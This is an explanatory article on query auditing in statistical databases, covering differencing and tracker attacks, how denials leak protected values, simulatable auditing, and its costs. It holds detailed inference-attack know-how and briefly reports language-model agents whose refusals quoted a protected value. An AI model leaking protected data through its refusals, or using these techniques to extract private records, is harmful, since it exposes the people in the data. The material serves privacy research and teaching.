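# Query auditing and the information that refusals reveal

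## What is query auditing, and how can a refusal carry information?

Query auditing means checking whether the answer to a new question, combined with the answers a database has already given, would disclose something the database's keeper must protect. If it would, the system refuses to answer. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1970s, often with censuses and medical records in mind. Early auditing methods took no account of the questions they refused, which was a mistake because a refusal can itself reveal the fact the keeper wanted to hide. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim first presented this result in 2005 and published the journal version, *Denials leak information*, in 2014. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), which proposes an auditing method for sums, maxima and other statistics, treats it as common knowledge that denials release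 information.

Databases are only the cleanest case. A press officer who flatly rejects three rumours and then declines to comment on a fourth makes a choice that the asker can see. So does a chatbot that explains five items on a list and balks at the sixth. In both cases the asker can reason backwards from the choice to whatever lies behind it. (Database researchers say "denial" where everyday English has "refusal". Both words mean a response that withholds the requested answer.)

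### Two harmless answers

A statistical database holds records about individual people and is used to answer questions about groups. The answers are aggregates, such as counts, totals and maximums. The database's keeper wants researchers to learn these aggregates without anyone learning the value in any one record.

Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, uses a table of eight sales commissions to show why the obvious safeguard of refusing questions about very small groups fails.

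| Employee | Quarter | Location | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Q1 | Domestic | 800 |
| Alice | Q1 | International | 200 |
| Bob | Q1 | Domestic | 500 |
| Mary | Q1 | Domestic | 1,200 |
| Mary | Q1 | International | 800 |
| Bob | Q2 | International | 1,500 |
| Mary | Q2 | Domestic | 500 |
| Jim | Q2 | Domestic | 1,000 |

Suppose the system refuses any sum over fewer than two records. It also refuses sums over more than six, because a sum that leaves out one record is nearly as revealing as a sum over that record alone. A colleague who wants Alice's domestic commission for the first quarter can't ask for it directly, so she asks for two totals that the rule allows. The total of all domestic commissions for that quarter covers three records and comes to 2,500. The total for everyone except Alice covers two records and comes to 1,700. The difference, 800, is Alice's commission.

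Limiting questions to larger groups doesn't protect individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) applies the same method to a medical database that the asker knows includes Mr. X. One question asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and the other asks how many people not named X have it. Each question covers nearly the whole database, yet the two counts differ by one exactly when Mr. X has the trait. The book calls this a differencing attack. Such attacks have also been carried out on real data. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list on data privacy, includes one against Israeli census data that Ziv described in 2013.

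Banning phrases like "except Alice" would not prevent the leak either. The asker could, for example, request the sum of Mary and Jim's four records, which is 3,500, and then the sum of those four plus Alice's domestic record, which is 4,300. The difference is again 800. Deng describes the general technique of padding the target record with a fixed group (a "tracker") and subtracting the padding afterwards. A rule that checks one question at a time cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from combining the answers.

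### What an auditor checks

In this literature, an auditor is software that keeps the history of questions and checks each combination. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline from online auditing. Offline auditing detects breaches after the fact by checking whether past questions and their true answers have already revealed anything forbidden. Online auditing tries to prevent breaches by taking questions one at a time and deciding, before answering each, whether the answer combined with all the earlier ones would reveal too much.

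An auditor needs a definition of the event it looks for, which the literature calls a compromise. In the classical definition, a compromise occurs when the asker can determine one person's value exactly. One stricter definition also counts it as a compromise if the asker can place a value within a narrow range, such as plus or minus 1. Another counts any large shift in the probability that the value lies in some small interval. An auditor that guards only against exact disclosure may allow the other kinds of compromise.

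For sums over ordinary numbers, the exact version has a simple solution. Each question can be written as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every record it includes. Over Alice, Bob and Mary's domestic records for Q1, the colleague's first question is (1, 1, 1) and her second is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1, 0, 0), and because that row contains a single one, the asker can isolate Alice's commission. Deng describes a system called Audit Expert that keeps the answered questions in a reduced form and denies a new one if adding it would let such a row appear. With *n* values in the database, the update takes on the order of *n*² steps. Audit Expert uses only the list of records each question covers, not the commissions themselves.

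That last property is easy to lose. Shmatikov's slides give three sums over four unknowns:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

If the unknowns can be any real numbers, these equations have infinitely many solutions and determine none of the four values, so Audit Expert would allow all three queries. Now suppose each unknown is 0 or 1, for instance whether a person has tested positive for something. The last two equations force x and y to be equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2, so both are 0. Then z and w must both be 1, and the asker knows all four results. Whether a set of answers is a compromise therefore depends on what the asker already knows about the possible values.

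When every value is zero or one, any sum could expose everyone in it. For example, if x + y = 2, both are 1. An auditor that denied every question with some possible compromising answer would therefore deny every sum. The natural alternative, raised in Shmatikov's slides, is to look up the actual values and deny only the questions whose true answers would expose someone. The system then answers far more questions, but its refusals become answer-dependent, meaning that the decision to refuse uses the hidden answer.

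Dwork and Roth object to auditing in general because a refusal may itself disclose something and because the checking can be computationally infeasible. If the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries form a differencing attack. Differential privacy, their own field, instead adds random noise to the answers so that any given output is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's record is in the data. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it successfully. Noise suits counts and averages, but it is much harder to see what adding it would mean for a system that chooses between explaining something and declining to.

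### Why a refusal is a message

An offline auditor can report only to the database's keeper. An online auditor's decision to answer or deny a query reaches the person who asked, so it is part of what the system releases. Deng concludes that if this decision depends on the actual data, it conveys information about the data, even when it is a denial.

Suppose a clinic gets telephone calls asking whether a named patient has a certain illness. The staff answer "no" if the patient is healthy and say that they can't discuss it if the patient is ill. A caller who gets the refusal can therefore infer that the patient has the illness, even though the staff never said so.

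Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers this case and all its milder relatives:

P(secret | refusal) ∝ P(refusal | secret) × P(secret)

P(secret) is the probability the asker gave a possible secret before asking. P(refusal | secret) is how often the system refuses when that secret is the true one. Multiplying the two for each possible secret and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the probability the asker should assign to each secret after a refusal. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") stands for this scaling.

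Say that one patient in ten has the illness. The clinic always refuses for ill patients, which gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and never refuses for healthy ones, which gives 0 × 0.9 = 0. All the weight falls on illness. Now let the staff refuse for some of the healthy patients as well, picking them at random:

| Share of healthy patients for whom the clinic refuses | Probability of illness after a refusal |
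|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

The caller's estimate stays the same only in the last row. A refusal discloses nothing if and only if it is equally likely under every secret that the asker still considers possible. When the clinic also refuses to answer about half of the healthy patients, a refusal still nearly doubles the caller's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill. Refusing to answer about healthy patients protects the ill ones, but it also means that the clinic answers fewer questions, and in the last row it answers none.

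People apply a rough version of this rule informally. Shmatikov's slides borrow an illustration from Nissim in which Colonel Oliver North declines to answer questions about the Iran-Contra arms deal, and David Duncan, Enron's former auditor at Arthur Andersen, declines to answer a congressional committee. Both men cited their constitutional rights. Observers tend to take such a refusal as an admission, but Bayes' rule supports a weaker conclusion, because an innocent witness with a cautious lawyer may also decline. The witness therefore falls somewhere in the middle rows of the table, depending on how often innocent people refuse to answer.

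The staff can achieve the last row's protection without refusing everybody. If they decide whether to refuse a call by considering only the question and what they have already told this caller, and never open the patient's file, nothing in the file can affect their choice. Such a refusal is answer-independent. Kenthapadi and his co-authors proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy, which formally requires that the asker be able to work out every refusal in advance from what they already know.

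### How much one refusal can carry

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. When a system either answers or refuses, the decision itself carries at most one bit on average, and less if the asker could largely predict it. At the clinic that refuses only for ill patients, the decision carries an average of about 0.47 bits per call if one patient in ten is ill.

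The limit of one bit per decision is an average, so it does not guarantee protection for a person exposed by a rare refusal. Nine calls in ten end in a "no" that the caller mostly expected, which conveys about 0.15 bits, but the tenth ends in a refusal that conveys 3.3 bits. The attacks on databases exploit this difference. The asker constructs a question that the auditor would deny under only one arrangement of the hidden values, so a single denial reveals all of them.

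An asker can also combine information from several decisions. Ten decisions can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish more than a million, if the asker can choose questions that split the remaining possibilities about evenly.

These calculations require a value for P(refusal | secret), which only someone who knows the rules for refusing can supply. Security engineers assume that the adversary knows them, following Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. The assumption is reasonable even for a clinic's unpublished telephone policy, because a caller can ask about themselves, then about a friend whose health they know, and work out the policy from the two replies. The researchers use the term "meta-inference" for a conclusion that someone draws from a refusal and knowledge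 of the rules.

### What a refusal can disclose

Some refusals leak information because they are badly worded. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a study of language-model agents, counted 895 adversarial trials in which the model already had a protected value in its context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of them, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. Better wording would have prevented those 27 leaks, but it would not help the clinic, whose staff already word their refusals well.

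Whatever its wording, a refusal can reveal the answer to the question being refused. Someone who had no particular figure in mind can learn one from the denial. For example, a denied question about a maximum can let someone calculate a salary.

Often, though, the asker already has a guess and wants to know whether it is true. The clinic's caller already suspects the illness, and a reporter who asks whether a certain programme exists has already heard of it. Confirming a guess takes few bits of information because the asker has already narrowed down the possibilities, and for the same reason it can do a lot of damage.

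A refusal can also reveal which of several candidates is dangerous. Suppose someone has a public list of six candidates, A to F, and knows that exactly one is harmful but not which. They ask a system to explain each in turn, and it explains all of them except D, which it refuses. The asker has learned nothing about how D works, and every fact about D may already have been in the library, but they now have the hazard label, the knowledge that D is the one to look up. Identifying one candidate out of six takes about 2.6 bits of information. The label is of very little use to someone who couldn't do anything with D, but someone with the skill to use D no longer has to investigate the other five.

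## How does a denied database query reveal the value it protects?

Turning an offline auditor into an online one seems easy. When a new question arrives, the system computes the true answer, adds the question and its answer to the list of earlier ones, and runs the offline check. If the longer list would expose someone, the system denies the question and removes it from the list. Otherwise it gives the answer.

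Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, showed that this construction fails even if the offline check never makes a mistake. The answers are safe when taken together, but the asker also sees which questions the system denied. Researchers on logical databases had studied refusals as early as 1983, but the designers of auditors had not allowed for them. In a later doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) reports that an attacker could use some of the earlier published auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

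Four attacks show how this works. Each assumes that the asker knows the auditor's rule and that the system gives exact answers. The second assumption limits the discussion very little. *QuerySnout* (2022), a paper on automating attacks against query systems, reports that auditing research has covered only systems that answer exactly.

### A sum and a maximum

A table holds three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a compromise means learning any one of them exactly. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. She then asks for their maximum, and the auditor denies the query.

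Suppose an asker knows that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. Their average is 5, so the largest is at least 5. If it were 8, she would learn that the other two add up to 7, but not which number is 8 or how the 7 is divided. That exposes nobody, so the auditor would answer. The same reasoning applies to any maximum above 5. If the maximum is exactly 5, all three numbers must be 5, because any number below 5 would require another above it. An answer would then expose all three. The auditor denies the question only in this case, so the asker can infer all three values from the denial, just as she could have from an answer.

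This attack needs luck, because with most tables the asker gets a harmless maximum and has to try three other people. But ties are common in real data, and three clerks on the same pay grade would be enough for the attack to work.

### A denial that needs one more answer

An auditor with a stricter definition of compromise can fail in a slower way. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent the asker from learning a value to within 1. Take that to mean confining it to a range one unit wide. (If the permitted range is two units wide instead, the ranges below double and nothing else changes.)

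The asker requests d₁ + d₂, and the auditor denies the query. The asker then works out which sums would have confined each number to a range at most one unit wide. Neither number can be negative, so a sum *s* of 100 or less places each between 0 and *s*. That range is narrow enough only if *s* is at most 1. A sum above 100 places each number between *s* − 100 and 100, which is narrow enough only if *s* is at least 199. From the denial, the asker can therefore conclude that either both numbers lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 99 and 100.

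By the auditor's definition this isn't yet a compromise, because each number could still be at either end of the scale. The asker now asks for d₂ + d₃. The auditor's list is empty because it dropped the denied question, and the true sum of 50 would on its own leave d₂ and d₃ anywhere between 0 and 50, so the auditor answers.

If d₂ were 99 or more, d₃ would be negative. So d₂ lies between 0 and 1, and the denial showed that d₁ is at the same end of the scale. Subtracting d₂ from 50 puts d₃ between 49 and 50. The asker has now narrowed all three numbers to small ranges, although the only answer she received did not involve d₁.

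The first denial occurs when both values are zero. If every value from 0 to 100 were equally likely, this would happen for only about one pair in 10,000. Values in real columns are seldom equally likely, though. In a table of unpaid debts or criminal convictions, most people may have a zero, which would make the denial much more common.

### One value in eight

Kenthapadi and colleagues also describe an attack that works through a whole table and doesn't depend on a lucky coincidence. It uses only maximums.

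An auditor checks a set of answered maximums by finding each person's ceiling, the highest value that person could have, which is the lowest maximum that covers them. The answers expose somebody if only one of the people covered by a maximum has a ceiling high enough to reach it. In a small example from Shmatikov, the maximum of persons 1 and 2 is 9, and the maximum of persons 1 and 3 is 4. Person 1 can't have more than 4, so person 2 must have the 9. The maximum of 4 exposes nobody, because either person 1 or person 3 could have it.

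Suppose no two salaries on a payroll are equal. The asker divides the staff into groups of four and requests the maximum salary in each group. The answer for one group is 10. She then leaves out one member of that group at random and requests the maximum of the other three.

If the person she left out isn't the top earner, the true answer is 10 again, which exposes nobody, so the auditor gives it. If she left out the top earner, the true answer is lower than 10. That answer would show that the remaining three all earn less than 10, so the person left out must earn 10. The auditor therefore denies the question, and the asker learns from the denial that this person earns exactly 10. Deng uses the same two questions to show that an auditor can leak information even when every question is of one type.

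The chance that she leaves out the top earner on this try is one in four. If she misses, one of the three people remaining earns 10, so she leaves out another at random and asks again, now with a one in three chance. If she misses twice, she moves on to the next group, because the only smaller question would be about one person. The auditor denies such a question whatever the salary is, so she would learn nothing from the denial.

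Her chance of success with a group is

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

On average, she learns one exact salary from half of the groups of four, or 12.5% of the salaries in the table. At a company with 1,000 employees, she could expect to learn about 125 exact salaries after some 690 questions. Groups of four work best for this attack. Groups of three would yield about 11.1% of the salaries, and groups of five would yield 12%.

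The attack works only if the salaries are distinct. If two people tied for the highest salary, leaving one of them out of the query would not lower the maximum, so the auditor would answer and the asker would learn no exact salary from that step.

### A whole column of zeros and ones

The worst case is a column of yes-or-no values, such as test results recorded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The asker requests the sum of each pair of neighbouring entries, starting with x₁ + x₂, then x₂ + x₃, and so on to the end of the column. Kenthapadi and colleagues adapted this attack from earlier work by Irit Dinur and Nissim.

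Suppose a database column contains only 0s and 1s, and a user asks for the sum of two neighbouring entries. If the entries differ, their sum is 1, which doesn't show which one is 1, so the auditor answers. If they are the same, the sum is 0 or 2 and would expose both, so the auditor denies the query. Either reply tells the user whether the two entries match. In the column 000111000, for example, the auditor would answer only for the third and fourth entries and for the sixth and seventh, so the user would learn where the values change.

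| Question | True sum | Reply | What the asker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | Denied | Same |
| x₂ + x₃ | 0 | Denied | Same |
| x₃ + x₄ | 1 | Answered | Different |
| x₄ + x₅ | 2 | Denied | Same |
| x₅ + x₆ | 2 | Denied | Same |
| x₆ + x₇ | 1 | Answered | Different |
| x₇ + x₈ | 0 | Denied | Same |
| x₈ + x₉ | 0 | Denied | Same |

The replies to these eight questions fit only two of the 512 possible columns. If the first entry is 0, the column is 000111000. If it is 1, the column is the complement, 111000111, in which every entry has the opposite value.

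To decide between the two columns, the asker requests x₂ + x₅ + x₈, which is 1 in the first column and 2 in the second. The auditor's list contains only two answers, x₃ + x₄ = 1 and x₆ + x₇ = 1, and neither involves the three people in the new question. Based on that list, a total of 1 could come from any of the three, so the auditor answers "1". The asker now knows all nine test results.

The three sums that the system released fit 48 different columns, so the column looks well protected if we consider only the answers. The asker got the remaining information she needed from six denials. In general, she needs *n* − 1 questions about neighbours and one more to recover *n* values. This is the same number of questions she would need if there were no auditor and she asked about each person in turn.

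The last step can fail. If all nine values are the same, the auditor denies every sum, and the asker can't tell nine zeros from nine ones. If the values alternate, the auditor answers all eight questions about neighbours. Its list then contains everything the asker has learned, so it denies any question that would separate the two remaining columns, whichever column is the real one. A long column with a good mix of values rarely fits either pattern. Even when it does, an asker whose own result is in the column can use her entry to choose between the two candidates.

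### What the denials have in common

In each attack, the asker lists every table that fits the answers so far, applies the auditor's rule to each one, and crosses out those for which the auditor would have replied differently. In the attack that uses the sum and maximum, the list begins with every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. After the auditor refuses to give the maximum, only 5, 5 and 5 remain.

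She can rule out tables because the auditor's decision depends on the new answer, which she doesn't have, and so varies between tables.

Shmatikov separates this leak from a more obvious fault, the auditor's failure to account for the questions it has already denied. The asker can use those denials to rule out tables that the auditor still treats as possible. Two of the attacks exploit this fault. An auditor that tracked what its denials had disclosed would have refused both the sum of 50 and the final question about the column of test results. The method in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* corrects the fault by working out what each denial discloses and using that in later decisions.

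A denial can itself reveal the protected values, and in that case keeping track of denials is not enough. If three numbers are all 5 and the system has already released their sum, 15, either giving or denying their maximum reveals all three. A denial would be safe only if the auditor's rule also denied the maximum for numbers such as 3, 4 and 8, so that a denial would not imply that all three are 5. Simulatable auditing does this systematically.

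Making the auditor more cautious does not help either if the caution depends on the hidden values. Some caution is unavoidable with yes-or-no data because checking counts exactly is co-NP-hard, as *QuerySnout* notes. No known exact method stays fast as the table grows. Shmatikov describes a quicker test that denies some safe questions along with the unsafe ones. It allows a set of questions only if every person has a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping their values would not change any of the answers, so the answers can't show which of them has the 1.

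Suppose an auditor applies this test to x₁ + x₂ as the first question. Only those two people appear in it, so each can only have the other as a counterpart. If the rest of the column contains both zeros and ones, the auditor will answer exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. The asker again learns from a denial that x₁ and x₂ are equal.

### Why random denials don't cure it

Denials leak information if the system denies only queries whose answers would reveal something protected. The system could weaken this leak, but not remove it, by also denying some harmless queries at random. Similarly, if a clinic refuses to discuss its sick patients and some of its healthy ones, a refusal still suggests that a patient is sick, though less strongly than if it refused only for sick ones.

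Suppose the auditor denies every unsafe question and a share *p* of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a denial multiplies the odds that the question was unsafe by 1/*p*. In the payroll attack, the person the asker leaves out of a group of four has a 25% chance of being the top earner. A denial raises that chance to 77% if the auditor also denies a tenth of the safe questions, and to 40% if it denies half of them.

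The asker can also repeat a question. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, it will soon answer a safe question. Even if it denies safe questions half the time, it will deny the same one ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten denials are strong evidence that the question is unsafe.

Recording each question and always giving it the same reply fails if the system can't recognize a reworded question. Dwork raises this objection in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* against systems that add random noise to their answers, and it applies equally to random denials. If the query language is rich enough, no procedure can always tell whether two differently worded questions mean the same thing. An auditor for simple sums can avoid this problem by comparing the lists of records that the questions cover. For instance, it would find that "everyone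 except Alice" and "Bob and Mary" cover the same people.

But recognising repeated questions doesn't help against different questions that depend on the same secret. In the example of three numbers that add up to 15, suppose there is one chance in a thousand that they are all equal. The auditor denies every unsafe question and a tenth of safe ones, and always gives the same reply to a repeated question. The asker requests the maximum, then the minimum, then the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. Each request is unsafe only if all the numbers are equal, so each denial multiplies the odds that they are equal by ten. One denial raises the probability that every number is 5 to only about 1%, but three denials raise it to about 50%.

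## What is simulatable auditing, and what does it cost?

A denial can leak information only if it depends on something the asker doesn't know. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore limit what the auditor may look at. When question qₜ arrives, the auditor must decide whether to answer using only the questions so far, q₁ to qₜ, and the replies it has already given, a₁ to aₜ₋₁. It may not use aₜ, the answer to the new question, or look anything up in the table. An auditor that follows this rule is simulatable.

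The idea comes from cryptography, where the usual way to prove that a message teaches someone nothing is to show that they could have produced it themselves. Shmatikov's slides draw the auditor beside a second program, the simulator. Both get the same questions and past answers, but only the auditor has a database behind it. If the simulator reaches the same decisions anyway, the asker could run it at home and know in advance which questions the auditor will deny. (Some auditors make random choices. For those, the simulator only has to deny with the same probability.)

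Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The auditor's inputs are the same for every table that fits the answers so far, so a denial is equally likely under all of them and doesn't change the asker's estimates. The auditor can therefore safely discard the questions it has denied.

Simulatability concerns an auditor's decisions to answer or refuse, and it doesn't guarantee that the answers are safe. An auditor that answers every question is simulatable, since anyone can predict what it will do, but it reveals the whole table. To protect the data, an auditor must also check its answers against a definition of compromise, and to stay simulatable it must do this without seeing the new answer. This is easy for sums of ordinary numbers and harder for maximums. For sums, Audit Expert looks only at which records each question covers, so it was simulatable two decades before the term existed.

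### Testing every possible answer

An auditor without access to the true answer to a new question can still compute what each possible answer would reveal. It denies the question if any answer consistent with the earlier questions and answers would expose somebody.

Suppose the system has given the maximum of four people's values as 10, and the asker now requests max(x₁, x₂, x₃). An auditor that looks up the true answer denies this only if it is below 10, which is how the payroll attack exposed the top earner. A simulatable auditor goes through the possibilities instead:

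| Possible answer | Does it fit the first answer? | What the asker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | x₄ is exactly 10 |
| 10 | Yes | Nobody's exact value |
| 11 | No | Not applicable |

An answer of 9 is possible and would expose x₄, so the auditor denies the question whatever the table contains. The asker could have written the same three rows herself, and after the denial she still doesn't know which of the four has the 10.

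The true answer could be any number, but the auditor needs to test only three candidates, because only the new maximum's position relative to the old one matters. Here 9 stands for everything below 10 and 11 for everything above it. With a longer history, Kenthapadi and colleagues' auditor sorts the earlier maximums whose groups share at least one person with the new question. It tests each of those values, one value in each gap between neighbours, one below the lowest and one above the highest. A list of *m* different values gives 2*m* + 1 candidates.

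For each candidate answer, the auditor finds each person's ceiling, which is the lowest maximum among the questions that include them. If nobody covered by a question has a ceiling as high as its maximum, no table fits and the auditor discards the candidate. If exactly one person does, that person must have that value, and the auditor denies the new question. It answers only if, under every remaining candidate, at least two people could have each maximum. A hundred earlier questions about 50 people each would mean at most 201 candidates and about 5,000 entries to check for each, or roughly a million steps, which is little work for a computer.

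The auditor does answer some questions about the group of four, such as max(x₁, x₂), because if the result were 9, either x₃ or x₄ could have the 10. In general, after one answered maximum, a new question about two or more people is safe if it omits either nobody or at least two members of the old group, and adds either nobody or at least two outsiders. Adding a single outsider is unsafe because a result above 10 would have to be theirs.

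Past answers can allow the auditor to answer a question it would otherwise deny. Suppose it has already disclosed that max(x₁, x₂, x₃) is 10 and max(x₃, x₄, x₅) is 4. Then x₃ is at most 4, so x₁ or x₂ must be 10. The auditor answers a request for max(x₁, x₂) because the result can only be 10. If max(x₃, x₄, x₅) had been 12 instead, x₃ could have been 10. A result of 9 for max(x₁, x₂) would have revealed that x₃ was 10, so the auditor would have denied the request.

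Against this auditor, the payroll attack on 1,000 employees yields the maximums of 250 groups but no individual salary. The auditor denies every query that leaves out one person. If salaries are distinct, three quarters of the first such queries would have returned the group's maximum again without disclosing anyone's salary. The auditor has to deny these too, so that denying the rest doesn't reveal who earns the maximum.

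The same test works with other definitions of harm. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* consider a rule that rejects a question if the answer would let an attacker assign a probability above 0.15 to the true secret. Suppose the secret is someone's age, with ten equally likely values, and the question separates two of them from the other eight. One answer would leave two ages at 50% each, and the other would leave eight at 12.5% each. Rejecting the question only when the true age is one of the two would reveal that it is in that pair. In the slides, the rule must therefore hold for every possible secret, so the system rejects the question for all ten ages. Deng applies the approach to systems that release whole tables with less precise entries, such as an age range instead of an exact age.

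### Why exact disclosure is the wrong thing to prevent

An auditor that guards only against exact disclosure can permit a lot of harm. Suppose a table holds 1,000 salaries and an asker requests the sum of each pair of neighbours, x₁ + x₂, then x₂ + x₃, and so on. Audit Expert answers all 999 questions, because no combination of them isolates a single salary. But anyone who knows one salary can now work out the rest. An employee in the table can subtract her own salary from a sum that includes it, subtract the result from the next sum, and continue until she has everyone's.

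The exact standard can also be absurdly strict when a simulatable auditor applies it. Suppose the asker knows that no salary is negative. A total of 0 is then a possible answer, and it would expose everyone it covers. An auditor that takes this into account must deny every total, including the total for all 1,000 employees, though nobody thinks the whole company works for free. (Audit Expert avoids this only by treating salaries as numbers that could be anything.)

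Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore define a partial compromise in terms of probability. They assume that the data come from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and they divide the range of possible values into γ intervals of equal width. Before any questions, the asker can say how likely it is that person *i*'s value lies in interval *I*. The answers change that probability. They are safe if, for every person and every interval,

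1/(1 + λ) ≤ P(xᵢ in *I* | answers) / P(xᵢ in *I*) ≤ 1 + λ

The number λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 1, the answers may at most double or halve any of these probabilities.

The definition is then a game with up to T rounds. In each round, the asker chooses a question based on everything she has seen so far, and the auditor answers or denies it. The asker wins if the answers ever stop being safe. The auditor meets the standard if no strategy gives the asker more than a probability δ of winning, taken over the random draw of the table and any random choices the players make.

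A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose two people's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the range is divided into ten equal intervals, and λ = 1. If the sum is 50, neither value can exceed 50. The probability that the first lies between 90 and 100 drops from 10% to zero, so the answer is unsafe, even though each value could still be anywhere from 0 to 50. Only sums within about 5 of 100 are safe, and about one table in ten has such a sum.

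By contrast, the total for 1,000 people almost always falls within 2,800 of 50,000, and a total in that range changes none of the probabilities by more than a fifth. To halve one of them, the total would have to differ from 50,000 by about 11,000, or twelve standard deviations. The probabilistic standard therefore blocks the sum of two values, which exact auditing of unbounded numbers would allow. It permits the total over 1,000 people because it can disregard possible answers that will practically never occur.

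### An auditor that samples

To apply this standard to sums, the auditor has to estimate, without looking at the new answer, how likely it is to be unsafe. In Kenthapadi and colleagues' method, the auditor randomly samples tables that fit all the answers so far, computes what the new answer would be in each, and checks whether releasing that answer would be safe. If too many of the sampled tables fail, the auditor denies the question.

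With three values between 0 and 100, the possible tables fill a cube. An answer such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 150 restricts them to a flat slice through the cube, and a further answer restricts them to a line within that slice. With *n* people, the cube has *n* dimensions, and answers restrict the tables in the same way. To generate a table, the auditor starts from a point in the slice and repeatedly jumps to a random point along a random direction within it. After enough jumps, the point is close to a fair random draw from the tables that remain possible. The method requires a reasonably well-behaved distribution, such as the uniform or the normal.

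The auditor denies the question if more than δ/(2T) of the sampled tables would produce an unsafe answer. For a hundred questions (T) and a permitted risk of 5% (δ), the threshold is one table in 4,000. The factor of two leaves room for sampling error. If the true share is below one in 2,000 for each question, the risk over a hundred questions stays below 5%.

None of these steps uses the hidden data, so the asker could run the same program and find out how likely a denial is. Occasionally, the real table will be one of the rare ones for which the answer is unsafe. The auditor's operator has the data and could check for this before releasing the answer, but a denial at that point would tell the asker that the real table is one of the rare ones. The system therefore has to release the unsafe answer, and δ is the probability that this ever happens.

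### What the asker loses

To keep its denials predictable, the auditor must withhold some answers that would have been harmless. The number withheld depends on the type of question and on how much of the history the auditor uses.

The crudest policies look only at the questions. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton proposed one for sums in *Secure Databases* (1979). Their system permits a sum only if it covers at least *k* people and shares no more than *r* of them with any earlier question. If the asker already knows *l* of the values, she needs at least

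(2*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*

questions to learn another, and the system stops answering before she gets that far. For sums of two people that overlap in at most one, the limit is three questions. That is exactly how many an attack takes, because adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₃ and subtracting x₂ + x₃ leaves 2x₁.

The overlap rule blocks simple subtraction, since two totals that differ by one person share nearly everybody else. It also severely limits how many questions the system can answer. If each question about 1,000 people must cover at least 100 of them and share at most one with any other question, the system can answer at most ten different questions, while by the formula the asker would need 199 to learn anything. Audit Expert also uses only the questions, but it does the algebra exactly and can answer up to 999 independent sums about the same people.

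That figure of 999 is a hard limit. Each sum that doesn't follow from earlier ones removes one degree of freedom from the unknown values, and after 1,000 of them the asker can solve for the whole table. Such limits are severe for a table of eight commissions but hardly matter for a national register. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) were the first to study how useful an auditor remains over a series of questions. They found that when the auditor's aim is to prevent exact disclosure, it denies few sum queries on large databases. The result is encouraging, but it applies to the standard that lets an employee work out the payroll from her own salary, and it leaves open how often the sampling auditor would refuse. Nabar and colleagues also built auditors for maximums, and for maximums mixed with minimums, under both the exact and the probabilistic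 standard.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes giving up simulatability and tracking what denials disclose instead, to try to recover some of the lost answers. Its method handles sums, maximums, minimums and deviations together, and checks them by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, for which good numerical methods exist. This is attractive where a denial discloses only a little, but it can't help where a single denial exposes someone, as in the example of the three equal numbers.

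### Computation, assumptions and collusion

Checking maximums takes little computation, but most other kinds of auditing take a lot. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that people considered even Audit Expert suitable only for small databases if it had to process queries as they arrived. Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in static mode, where it runs in advance, and can then handle large databases. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing methods as requiring a lot of time and space. It finds these requirements excessive for arbitrary statistics over real numbers when the auditor must prevent anyone from narrowing a value to a small interval.

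Some of this computation is probably unavoidable. Exact auditing is NP-hard for yes-or-no data, and Francis Chin proved in 1986 that it is also NP-hard when the asker may combine sums with maximums. The probabilistic sum auditor faces a related difficulty, because the probability that a value lies in some interval is a ratio of two volumes in a space with as many dimensions as there are people, and no fast exact method for computing such volumes is known. Sampling gives good estimates in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the table. But with a threshold of one table in 4,000, the auditor still needs tens of thousands of sampled tables for each question. For 1,000 people and ten intervals, it must then estimate 10,000 probabilities for each of those tables, using further samples.

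The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution, which the auditor may use because the asker is supposed to know it too. If the database's keeper estimates the distribution from the table, the decisions depend on the data again and the proof no longer applies. An asker may also know much more than the distribution. Someone who knows 999 of the 1,000 salaries can subtract them from a total that the auditor considered safe and find the last one. No auditor can rule this out without assuming something about what people know. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton express that assumption as a number, *l*.

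Users can cause the same problem by colluding. If the auditor keeps a separate history for each user, one can request the total of all domestic commissions and another the total without Alice's. Neither request is improper on its own, but the two answers together reveal her commission. The obvious remedy is to keep a single history for all users, but then the auditor bases its decisions on answers that the person asking may not have seen.

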